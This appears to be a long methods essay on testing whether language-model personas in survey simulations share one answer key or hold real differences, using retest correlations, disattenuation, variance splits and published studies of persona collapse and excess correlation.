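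Even good personas may contribute little to an accurate result. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and answer a personality questionnaire as each user. With a fresh call for each question, GPT-4's scores for openness were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Random draws from a general population's scores were off by 0.68, and GPT-4 without any posts was off by 0.58, so much of its advantage over random draws did not depend on the posts. With the posts, it was off by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter, as one would expect if it rated nearly everyone as open.

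A persona study needs control rows for the same reason. The simplest way to get them is to run the same prompts without a persona. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its no-persona prompt once for every survey participant. Doing the same here would give a control table with 200 rows, and the researcher could compare its eigenvalues directly with those of the persona table. If the two tables have the same key and similar eigenvalues, the persona descriptions had little effect. The control rows should stay in a separate table, because adding them to the main one would make the default key look more common among the personas.

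Leaving out the persona also shortens the prompt and removes the instruction to answer as somebody else, and either change could affect the answers. Shuffling the personas' details avoids this problem. The researcher reassigns each detail at random among the personas, so a farmer might get a nurse's politics and a third person's age, and discards impossible combinations. The prompts keep the same form and nearly the same overall mix of details. If the farmer's own details matter, two runs of the original farmer should agree more closely than a run of the original and a run of the shuffled version.

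Rows from prompts that include only part of the description can show which details matter. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares full personas with prompts that give no background, only a country, or only a single attribute such as sex. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses five levels of detail. If adding a party to the prompt changes the key but adding further details does not, the 200 life stories have contributed little more than their party labels.

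## Separating sampling noise from lasting differences between personas

Two personas may answer differently because they have different keys, or only because of sampling noise. Running every persona twice helps to separate these causes, since two runs of the farmer persona have the same key and can differ only by chance. The correlation between the two runs' answers across questions, called the retest correlation, measures how much noise affects the answers. A researcher can use it to estimate how closely the farmer's and the nurse's answers would correlate if they had the same key, and compare that estimate with the actual correlation.

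### The corrected correlation

For this test, a persona's key is the list of average answers it would give over an unlimited number of runs. On an agree-or-disagree question, the average is the probability of "agree". Each run's answers differ from the key by chance, and these differences are independent and average zero if every answer comes from a fresh call. Anders and colleagues rely on the same two conditions for their product rule, which gives the correlation between two rows as the correlation between their keys multiplied by each row's correlation with its own key.

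Let cᵢ be the correlation between one run of persona i and that persona's key. Two runs of persona i have the same key, so the correlation between their keys is 1 and

retest correlation of i = cᵢ × cᵢ = cᵢ².

If the keys of personas i and j correlate at ρ, then

correlation between i and j = cᵢ × cⱼ × ρ.

Multiplying the two personas' retest correlations and taking the square root gives cᵢcⱼ. Dividing by this removes the noise and leaves the corrected correlation:

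ρ = (correlation between i and j) / √(retest correlation of i × retest correlation of j).

If all personas share one key, this should be 1 for every pair, apart from chance error.

Spearman published the correction in 1904. Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that it helps to tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* applies it to comparisons between brains and artificial neural networks, using two halves of the recorded neurons in place of two runs.

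A correlation with a noise-free prediction needs a smaller correction than a correlation between two repeats. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* notes that this is because only one of the two things being correlated contains noise. To compare a persona with a fixed list of answers, the researcher should therefore divide the measured correlation by the square root of that persona's retest correlation alone.

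The table below works through three pairs of personas. In each pair, both personas have the same retest correlation.

| Retest correlation | Correlation between the personas | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The personas in the first row agree with each other as closely as each agrees with itself, so they appear to share a key. In the second row, sampling noise would reduce the correlation to 0.64 if the personas shared a key, but the actual correlation is half that. If the keys are true-false with equal numbers of each answer, they agree on about 75% of the questions.

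The last pair has the highest correlation, 0.85, but its keys still differ. These personas hardly ever change their answers, so even the small gap between 0.85 and 0.95 is informative. True-false keys that correlate at 0.89 agree on about 95% of the questions, so the two personas' keys would differ on about two of 40 questions, and whether that matters depends on which questions those are.

Personas can favour the same answers and still have a corrected correlation below 1. Suppose the farmer and the nurse favour the same answer to each of 40 questions. The farmer gives it 95% of the time on the first 20 and 60% of the time on the rest, while the nurse's percentages are reversed. If the favoured answer is "agree" for half of each set and "disagree" for the other half, the corrected correlation is only 0.42. The personas differ in how firmly they answer, so it helps to compare their most common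 answers as well. Like any correlation, this one also doesn't measure differences in level, such as one persona answering "agree" more often overall.

### Why fresh runs suit the test

Retests are harder to interpret for people than for language models. Someone who answers the same questionnaire ten days later may remember their first answers, which makes the retest correlation too high, or may have changed their mind, which makes it too low. A bad mood can also affect all of one day's answers. A fresh model run has no memory of earlier answers, and the model's weights don't change between runs unless the provider updates the model.

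The researcher still has to randomize the order of the options and the direction of the statements in each run, or shared answering habits will push the corrected correlations towards 1.

Fresh runs are also cheap enough to repeat many times, which helps when the answers are very noisy. If the true retest correlation is 0.05 and there are 40 questions, more than a third of the estimates will be negative by chance, and the formula may then require the square root of a negative number. The remedy is to average several runs of each persona. If single runs correlate at r, averages of n runs correlate at

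nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For r = 0.05, averaging 20 runs raises the retest correlation to 0.51. At the prices that Li, Wang and colleagues estimated for GPT-6 Astra, 20 runs of 200 personas on 40 questions would cost about 80 dollars, plus the cost of any written reasoning. Psychologists face the same problem with tasks made up of many short trials. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* shows that typical noise can shrink the correlation between two tasks from 0.78 to 0.33, and recommends running many more trials.

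### Where the test breaks down

At temperature zero, two runs of the same persona are nearly identical, so the retest correlation is close to 1 and the correction changes almost nothing. Every difference between two personas' answers then counts as a difference between their keys, however trivial its cause. Suppose two personas differ only in their hobbies, and the model is almost evenly split on ten of the 40 questions. A tiny effect of the hobbies can tip each of those ten answers either way, so the personas will disagree on about five of them, and their corrected correlation will be about 0.75. At temperature 1, each persona would give either answer about half the time on each of the ten questions, and the corrected correlation would be close to 1.

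More runs can't make up for too few questions. With five questions, two unrelated keys can easily correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 by chance, and one extreme question can dominate the corrected correlation, just as it can dominate the eigenvalue ratio.

### Chance error in the estimate

Even with 40 questions, the corrected correlation for a single pair is imprecise. Suppose the farmer and the nurse, two of the 200 personas in the one-key example, each have two runs. If the researcher averages the four correlations between the farmer's runs and the nurse's, the corrected correlation has a standard error of about 0.24. The true value is 1, but estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 would not be unusual.

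Schumacker advises reporting any value above 1 as 1, and regards such values as a sign that the errors aren't random. With so few questions, chance alone can produce them. Capping them would also bias this test, because about half of the pairs in a one-key table should exceed 1. If the researcher cut these to 1 and kept the low ones, the average would fall to about 0.90 and the personas would seem to have slightly different keys. It is better to average the values before any capping.

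A resampling interval shows how uncertain the result is. The researcher draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the corrected correlation. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, Moss (2019) points out that an earlier resampling method treated the retest correlations as known, and argues that an interval should allow for error in all three correlations. The researcher can allow for this error by recalculating all three for each new set of questions. For an average over many personas, the researcher should also resample the personas, leaving out any pair that matches a persona with its own copy.

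An interval from 0.97 to 1.02 would be good evidence that the keys are practically the same. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 also includes 1, but it is just as compatible with keys that disagree on a fifth of the questions.

With ten runs of each persona, the researcher can also use a shuffle test. This involves pooling the 20 farmer and nurse runs, splitting them at random into two sets of ten, recalculating the corrected correlation, and repeating the process many times. If the descriptions have no effect, the correlation from the real farmer and nurse split should be similar to those from the random splits.

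The average over all pairs can hide a small group of personas with a different key. If 190 personas share one key and ten share an unrelated one, fewer than 10% of the pairs involve different keys, so the average corrected correlation is still about 0.90. A table of the corrected correlations, with similar personas next to each other, would show the ten as a separate block.

### Splitting the variance

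The same repeated runs can be analyzed one question at a time. Suppose 80% of all answers to a question are "agree", which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If every persona agrees with probability 0.8, all of this variance lies within personas. If 160 personas always agree and 40 always disagree, the poll result is still 80%, but all of the variance lies between personas.

To separate lasting differences from sampling noise, the researcher averages each persona's runs and calculates the variance of these averages. This variance still includes some noise, equal to the within-persona variance divided by the number of runs, which the researcher subtracts. The researcher then divides the remaining between-persona variance by the total variance to get the lasting share. If the personas share one key, the lasting share should be about zero on every question.

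Suchecki and Florès ran this analysis on GPT-5-mini, which has a fixed temperature of 1. They asked 1,000 of their personas 15 questions, three times each, for 45,000 answers in total. On average, 82.5% of the variance was between personas and 17.5% was between repeated answers from the same persona. They left out their other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they had run it at temperature zero and expected its repeated answers to vary very little.

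For that model and those questions, this result rules out the simplest account, in which the persona has no effect. But it doesn't show that there are many viewpoints, because two keys are enough to produce a large lasting share. If half of the personas follow a key that makes them agree on some question with probability 0.95, and the other half follow a key that makes them agree with probability 0.05, the lasting share is 81%. Run-to-run noise also supplied little of the missing variety, since it was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their attributes left unexplained.

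The share of variance due to lasting differences between personas ranged from 94.7% for personal responsibility for the climate down to 64.5% for interest in politics. Yet repeated answers matched most often on interest in politics, 92.1% of the time. In the main sample, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of personas, so there was little variance, and the few answers that changed between runs accounted for much of it. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that sampling noise is a small share of the variance.

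The split also depends on which personas the researcher chooses. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores on an ADHD index, and differences between repeated conversations accounted for 6.8%. But the study used personas designed to show the trait at high, moderate and low intensity, so their scores should differ widely. With a set of similar personas, the persona would account for a smaller share of the variance, even if the model followed every description equally well.

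Real people seem to be less consistent than GPT-5-mini's personas. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used data from people who had answered the same questions more than once. After subtracting the average answer to each question, it found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. The comparison is rough because Suchecki and Florès used different questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* also tested whether a language model could predict the stable part, meaning each person's lasting departures from the average answers. The model recovered about 10% of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Personas can therefore be stable and still lack most of the lasting differences between the people they represent.

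### Noise that looks like independent thinking

The most direct evidence on false variety comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They built personas from the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys:

- an online survey of 622 people, with 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, which most respondents answered again ten days later
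- the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, crime and abortion
- a survey of 1,284 people on federal spending in five areas, most of whom also took part in a follow-up

They ran all three surveys on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and only the first on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. For the open models, they read the probability of each possible answer directly, so they could calculate the variance split without repeated runs.

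With all three models, the personas' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the personas' answers as in real people's, and personas from the same party differed less from each other than real party members do. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, though this may be partly because it answered the whole questionnaire in one call.

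Researchers have tried to weaken such patterns by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, or adding life stories. Bang and colleagues tested whether these remedies produced lasting differences between personas. They measured reliability as the share of variance due to lasting differences, averaged over questions and divided by the human retest correlation. On the ten-day survey, Qwen's personas reached only 33% to 59% of the human level with these remedies.

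The table below gives some of their results for Qwen on that survey, after they adjusted every method's answers to match the real percentages within each party. The correlation error combines the differences between simulated and real correlations across all 91 pairs of questions. An error of 1.10 means a typical difference of about 0.12 per pair, and 2.54 means about 0.27.

| Personas | Correlation between unrelated issues (human = 1) | Reliability (human = 1) | Correlation error |
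|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Plain, made consistent | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| With added stable traits | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| A second sample of real people | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A higher temperature reduced the plain personas' correlation error, but it did so by making their answers more random. Spearman's formula, applied to questions instead of personas, explains why this works. If two issues correlate at 0.6 before noise and the answers to both have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.54. If the reliability falls to 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.24, although the personas' underlying views are just as strongly correlated as before.

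To make the plain personas consistent, Bang and colleagues sharpened their answer probabilities, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and the excess correlations returned. The same happened to personas with life stories or instructions to be diverse, whose errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.51.

The noise would also mislead anyone who used the personas to study changes of opinion. Real respondents switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases over ten days. With the usual remedies, Qwen's personas did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened to change their views.

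This lack of reliability was mainly in Qwen. Most of Gemma's personas were close to the human level of reliability, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as reliable as people. Their opinions were still too closely linked, so good reliability doesn't guarantee realistic variety.

### Adding stable traits

Bang and colleagues then added lasting differences to the descriptions. They gave each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six basic values, and positions on particular issues relative to others with similar politics. A strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than most like-minded people on climate and noticeably more liberal on banking. They drew these traits at random and made departures from the party line more common among less engaged personas. They kept each persona's traits fixed and sharpened its answers.

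On Qwen, this brought the correlation between unrelated issues close to the human level while keeping reliability at 95%. The life-story personas had a slightly lower correlation error (1.46 versus 1.68) but less than half the reliability. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, the added traits gave the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys, though the advantage was clear only on the first two and uncertain on the third. Rewording the questions lowered reliability for every method on Qwen, but the personas with added traits could still reach 90% of the human level.

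When Bang and colleagues replaced the traits with hobbies and daily routines, Qwen's error rose from 1.68 to 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the gain. Most of the improvement came from stating positions on particular issues, which had little effect on other issues. When prompts stated positions on only three of the five issues, answers on the other two were still correlated with the rest 1.53 times as strongly as real people's answers were, compared with 1.55 times for plain personas.

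So the new variety came largely from the researchers' random draws. On Qwen, adding similar draws directly to the answer probabilities worked almost as well as putting them in the prompt (an error of 1.74 compared with 1.65, at equal reliability). This hardly helped on Gemma, which produced realistic answers only when the prompt included the traits.

At 90% of human reliability, the remaining error was still 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as the error between two samples of real people. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers within each party on GPT-6.1-Sol, the traits did worse than a simple instruction to be diverse (2.22 compared with 1.91), because the model applied each stated position too uniformly to all questions on that issue. The personas also overreacted to news stories. A story about a relevant subject moved the answers of real people by 0.10 standard deviations, those of plain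 Qwen personas by 0.64, and those of Qwen personas with added traits by 0.39 to 0.48.

### Temperature as false variety

A higher temperature can make answers more varied without adding viewpoints. In the example with 200 personas and one key, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns an 80–20 result into 67–33. Two personas then differ on about 18 of the 40 questions instead of 13. The simulated public looks more divided, but the corrected correlation is still 1 and the lasting share is still zero.

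A higher temperature hides any real differences between personas. Suppose half of the personas favour "agree" on a question and half favour "disagree", each with probability 0.8 at temperature 1. The overall split is 50–50 at every temperature, but the lasting share falls a great deal as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | First half who agree | Second half who agree | Lasting share of variance |
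|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 78% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 11% |

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) found that temperature added less variety than changing the prompt did. In one experiment, small open models were asked which colour they associated with each of 199 words. Each of 150 simulated people answered twice, so the researchers could compare variation within a person with variation between people. No model matched the human level on their measure.

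Across these experiments, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia added more variety than personas did, even when their words were scrambled. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had about 7 billion parameters, and newer ones may respond more sensibly to descriptions. Still, a corrected correlation below 1 isn't enough to show a difference in viewpoint, because irrelevant text can also change a model's answers in a repeatable way. Rows that begin with unrelated text of the same length would show how much difference to expect from irrelevant text alone.

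If a model answers the whole questionnaire in one call, a higher temperature could still bring out viewpoints it rarely expresses, because an unusual early answer can shape the later ones. A retest would count such a viewpoint as noise, since the next run of the same persona may not express it. To find it, the researcher would have to treat each run as a separate informant.

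## Personas that differ only through a few cues in the prompt

If a language model bases every answer on a few details in the persona's description, such as religion and age, the farmer and the nurse have different answer keys, and a test for a single key won't find one. But personas with the same details differ only by sampling noise, whereas real people with the same details disagree. Running each persona twice can't reveal this, because a cue affects the answers as consistently as an individual difference would. The researcher has to compare the personas with real people who fit the same descriptions.

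### How much the description determines

Suchecki and Florès published such a comparison in November 2026. They drew 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 in all, and described each person with 31 of their survey answers. These covered the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered as each person, with a separate call for each of 15 other questions that the real people had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

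For people and models alike, the researchers used regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, and tested the predictions on respondents they had left out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variance that the regression predicts. Because the models' answers varied less overall than people's, the researchers also put the result on a common scale:

explained variance = R² × (variance of the synthetic answers) / (variance of the human answers).

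The variances in the table below are multiples of the variance of people's answers. Every figure is an average over the 15 questions, so the rows don't multiply exactly.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

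The description therefore accounts for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. On whether children should learn obedience, the explained variance was about 1.22 for both models, so the descriptions alone made the personas differ more than real people do for all reasons combined. On interest in politics, the description explained less variation in the models' answers (0.100 and 0.054) than in people's (0.208), because both models gave most personas the same answer.

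Sampling noise accounted for two-thirds of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers that the attributes left unexplained (0.098 of 0.147), which leaves little room for individual differences. The attributes left much more variance unexplained in people (0.808), and the same amount of noise would be only 12% of it.

Some of the 0.808 is noise too, since people answer carelessly or change their minds. Suchecki and Florès calculated that if only half of the variance in people's answers were stable, the corrected R² would be 0.383 for people, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. On a typical question, the gap would close only if more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers were noise.

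### Cues that resemble the question

Country, life circumstances and values each accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, whereas in GPT-5-mini values accounted for 70% and country for 9%. The model relied most on values whose meaning was close to the question. For example, how much a persona cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people, for whom country mattered more. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% in GPT-5-mini and 14% in people.

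On any single question, the models' answers reflected at least as many cues as people's did. The effective number of attributes behind the predictable variation was about seven for GPT-5-mini, eight for Gemini and six for people. The models' answers are narrow across questions because the same few values shape many of them.

To test whether GPT-5-mini depended on the three most influential attributes for each question, Suchecki and Florès removed them and had it answer again as 1,000 of the personas. Deleting the three lines lowered the explained variance from 0.427 to 0.230, and replacing their values with "not recorded" lowered it to 0.219. More than half of the answers changed, compared with about 30% between identical runs.

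Answers became more uniform when three of the 31 attributes were removed from the prompt, with the most common answer's average share rising from 45% to 55%. The model also relied more heavily on the remaining 28 attributes, which explained a variance of 0.184 when the prompt contained all 31 and 0.230 when it contained only those 28. In an earlier version of the experiment, which removed only the leading attribute, the second-ranked attribute became the leading one on 13 of the 15 questions.

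Removing the persona's income situation, health and main activity reduced the explained variance by about 90% for life satisfaction, but increased it by about a quarter for allowing immigration by people of a different ethnic group. So leaving a sensitive detail out of a persona doesn't make the answers independent of the description, because they may depend more on another detail instead.

### The typical answer for a description

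The personas' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they were based on, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression reached 0.44 from the same attributes, though it also used other people's answers to the same questions. Lam and colleagues found a similarly weak match in Singapore, where a persona's answers overlapped with the matched person's only about 40% of the time.

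The models came closer to the average answer of people with the same attributes. Suchecki and Florès estimated this average from the regression, and it correlated with the personas' answers at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers.

The product rule from the consensus models explains how both results can hold. If a persona resembles its real counterpart only through the typical answer, the two should correlate at about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The actual correlations are barely higher, so the models extracted almost nothing about individuals from the attributes that the regression missed.

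Scoring above 0.44 is also fairly easy, because a person's answer includes an individual part and noise that the typical answer leaves out. A persona that always gave the typical answer would score 1. The models' rule therefore differs considerably from the one that best fits people. Their average answers were also off by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations, generally towards more political confidence, more concern about climate change and less religion.

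### Two ways to centre the table

Consensus analysis and ordinary survey analysis both start from the response matrix. Consensus analysis correlates informants, so it subtracts each informant's average over the questions, while survey analysis correlates questions and subtracts each question's average over the informants.

Suppose half of the personas are religious and half are secular, and they rate the acceptability of four actions from 1 to 7.

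| | Stealing | Divorce | Euthanasia | Helping a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious personas | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Secular personas | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average of all personas | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Religious, minus the average | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Secular, minus the average | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

A religious persona's ratings correlate with a secular persona's at 0.90, so a consensus analysis finds a strong shared key. Subtracting each question's average across personas changes the correlation to −1. When informants are equally competent, those averages are the estimate of the shared key, so subtracting them removes the agreement that consensus analysis is meant to detect and leaves only the disagreement.

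Both results correctly describe the same table. The personas agree about which actions are best and worst, and they disagree about two in the middle. Stealing and helping a stranger contribute nothing to the survey analysis, because a question that everyone answers identically has no variance and so cannot correlate with anything. A researcher who studies only the correlations between questions may therefore miss the shared key.

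### Counting the dimensions

Suchecki and Florès used the survey method of centring to measure how many independent ways the personas differed. They calculated the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the 15 questions, and from them the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the questions are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 15²/15 = 15. If one cue determines every answer, one eigenvalue is 15, the rest are 0, and the ratio is 1. Among the 12,442 respondents with complete answers, the ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

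For M questions, the same quantity equals

M / (1 + (M − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared correlation between two different questions. Working backwards from the reported ratios, a typical correlation between questions was about 0.20 in people, 0.38 in Gemini and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini. Bang and colleagues found the same kind of excess correlation between unrelated issues.

If personas share one key and their noise is independent, the questions are uncorrelated and the participation ratio is close to its maximum, so a low ratio is not a sign of one shared key. For the 200 personas with one key and 40 questions, the ratio would be about 33, short of 40 only because of chance correlations. If half of those personas followed a second key that agreed with the first on 20 questions, the ratio would drop to about 17.

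A low ratio is therefore evidence against pure noise around one key and suggests a few keys or a few cues. The regression results here are better explained by cues. If there were only two or three keys, the personas would split the same way on every question, but the leading attribute changed from one question to another.

Noise weakens correlations and so raises the participation ratio, but Suchecki and Florès corrected only R² for noise, so the comparison with people needs some caution. *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that 61% of the variance in people's answers to other questions was stable. As a rough adjustment, if the same share is stable here, and 82.5% is stable for GPT-5-mini, the ratios fall to about 6 for people and 4 for GPT-5-mini. People's answers would still have more dimensions, but the difference would be much smaller than in the raw figures.

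### People who share the same details

When persona descriptions contain no values, a single cue can account for most of the agreement between simulated and real survey averages. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 people from each of 30 countries in the same European survey, using two small open models and 42 questions. With only age and sex in the prompt, the country averages from Qwen 2.5 7B had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and the name alone did equally well. Adding further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve the results.

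Within countries, the median correlation between the personas' answers and those of the matched people was at most 0.03. Predictions from five demographic facts correlated with people's answers at 0.21. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the variance within countries was noise, so personas from the same country nearly shared one answer key. This was partly due to the answer format. On 22 of the questions, naming the ends of the scale in words instead of giving only numbers raised the within-country correlation from 0.01 to 0.08.

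In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested whether personas with the same details vary as much as people with the same details. They took groups such as women in their thirties from two American surveys, and had six models generate 100 respondents with the same attributes as each group. For each real person, they measured the distance to the generated respondent with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means the generated respondents cover the group as well as a second sample of people would.

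| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Independent draws from the group's real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Draws that also reproduce correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The independent draws amount to one key per group with the right amount of noise, and they came closer to real people than any of the models did. They had an unfair advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the draws to the same people the draws were supposed to match. When the researchers corrected the models' percentages on each question, all six models did better than the independent draws, so wrong percentages explain part of the failure. But no setting they tried did better than the draws with realistic correlations. Generating more respondents helped only slowly. By extrapolation, three of the models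 would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to cover 100 people as well as another 100 people would.

### The "correct answer" effect

GPT-3.5, an older model, gave the same answer to some questions whatever kind of person the prompt described. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times each. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, although the questions had no correct answers. For example, GPT-3.5 answered in every run that it was impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 17% of people in a large human study thought it permissible. It gave the same answer in all 982 further runs where the prompts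 described people with random combinations of age, race, religion and education.

Some of these uniform answers depended on the order of the options rather than their content. With the options in their original order, the model identified as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed them, it identified as strongly liberal in 99.3%, because it nearly always picked the last option. Three of the nine "correct answers" they tested this way did not hold up when the order was reversed, but the trolley answer did.

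Newer models can be just as rigid for a given persona. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer each of 20 opinion questions 50 times as each of five personas. For 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. This shows that there was little sampling noise, but not that the personas agreed with each other, because answers that depend on cues in the prompt could be just as consistent.

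Jang and colleagues attribute the rigidity largely to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. They asked successive versions of an open model, OLMo-2, to answer at random with specified probabilities. The error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose at every stage of that training, from 0.236 to 0.442. But GPT-4o could describe a range of opinion that its personas didn't express. Its error was 0.22 when the researchers asked it to estimate the public's answers in a single call, and 0.46 when they polled 100 personas. A narrow persona sample is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about minority views.

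### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it persona collapse when personas that differ on many attributes give similar answers. They built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies, and tested them on eight models, mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Playing these personas, the models completed a 44-question personality test, rated 131 moral scenarios and wrote short self-introductions.

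The study treats each set of answers as a point in space and measures the spread of the points in three ways:

- Coverage starts with a sphere around each real person that reaches to that person's near neighbours. It is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona.
- Uniformity compares the distances from random locations to the nearest persona with the distances between neighbouring personas. It is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the personas form tight clusters.
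- Complexity estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary around each point.

On the personality test, a sample of 2,058 Americans had a uniformity of 0.57 and a complexity of 14.4. Personas from seven of the eight models formed tighter clusters (0.65 to 0.91), with a complexity of only 4.6 to 7.3 and a coverage of 0.16 to 0.80. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, had a complexity of 22.3 but a coverage of 0.06, so its personas varied in ways that real people don't. Adding more personas hardly changed these results.

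Further training for role-play made the personas less varied. After training on literary characters, Llama-3.1-8B's coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and it chose the middle option in 84% of its answers. Similar training reduced Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. A version also trained with reinforcement learning had higher complexity than the version without it (6.8 against 4.6), but its coverage was only 0.38.

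Most of the models that followed their descriptions closely also exaggerated them. Where personas' scores matched their assigned traits best, those with high and low levels of a trait differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. If we sorted real people by their scores on a trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by only about 4. Xiao and colleagues instead use psychology's usual standard, by which a difference of 2 is already huge, but that standard is too strict here because it comes from comparisons between ordinary groups.

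The results for moral scenarios are harder to interpret. The literary version of Llama was the most tightly clustered model on personality but had the highest complexity on moral questions. Xiao and colleagues read this complexity as diversity, but pure noise around one answer key would also produce it. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings, so that cue had almost no effect. Repeat runs would show whether other attributes had an effect. For the self-introductions, the researchers had three samples per persona, and 83% of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's style was between samples of the same persona.

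### What persona samples get right

Cue-driven answers can still give good estimates for groups, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned real people's answers about their values into short descriptions, and had 12 models use them to answer other questions from the World Values Survey. In most combinations of model and country, this gave averages closer to the real ones than prompts with only a country or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana, and a fairly small number of personas was enough to get much of the improvement.

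The answers varied too little, so Abels and colleagues widened each set of answer probabilities without changing its average. This brought the spread close to that of real surveys, but it adds random noise, as a higher temperature does, rather than new viewpoints.

Personas can also express unusual combinations of values when the prompt supplies them. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten cultural variables. They placed the personas on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges societies from traditional to secular and from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. The personas covered a much wider area than the averages of real countries do, and their answers to a separate set of questions broadly followed the patterns of real demographic groups. Part of the spread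 was built in, because the descriptions stated each persona's happiness, trust and national pride, and the map's coordinates depend on answers about the same subjects. The result is still good evidence that the model that answered the questions responds to stated values, which a model with one answer key for every persona would not do.

For comparisons between countries, even a moderately accurate persona sample may add little to existing surveys. Wang estimated each country's average answers from those of its neighbours, without using a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, these estimates had a typical error of 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the personas, and they ranked the countries about as well as the personas did.

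## Consensus analyses of language models so far

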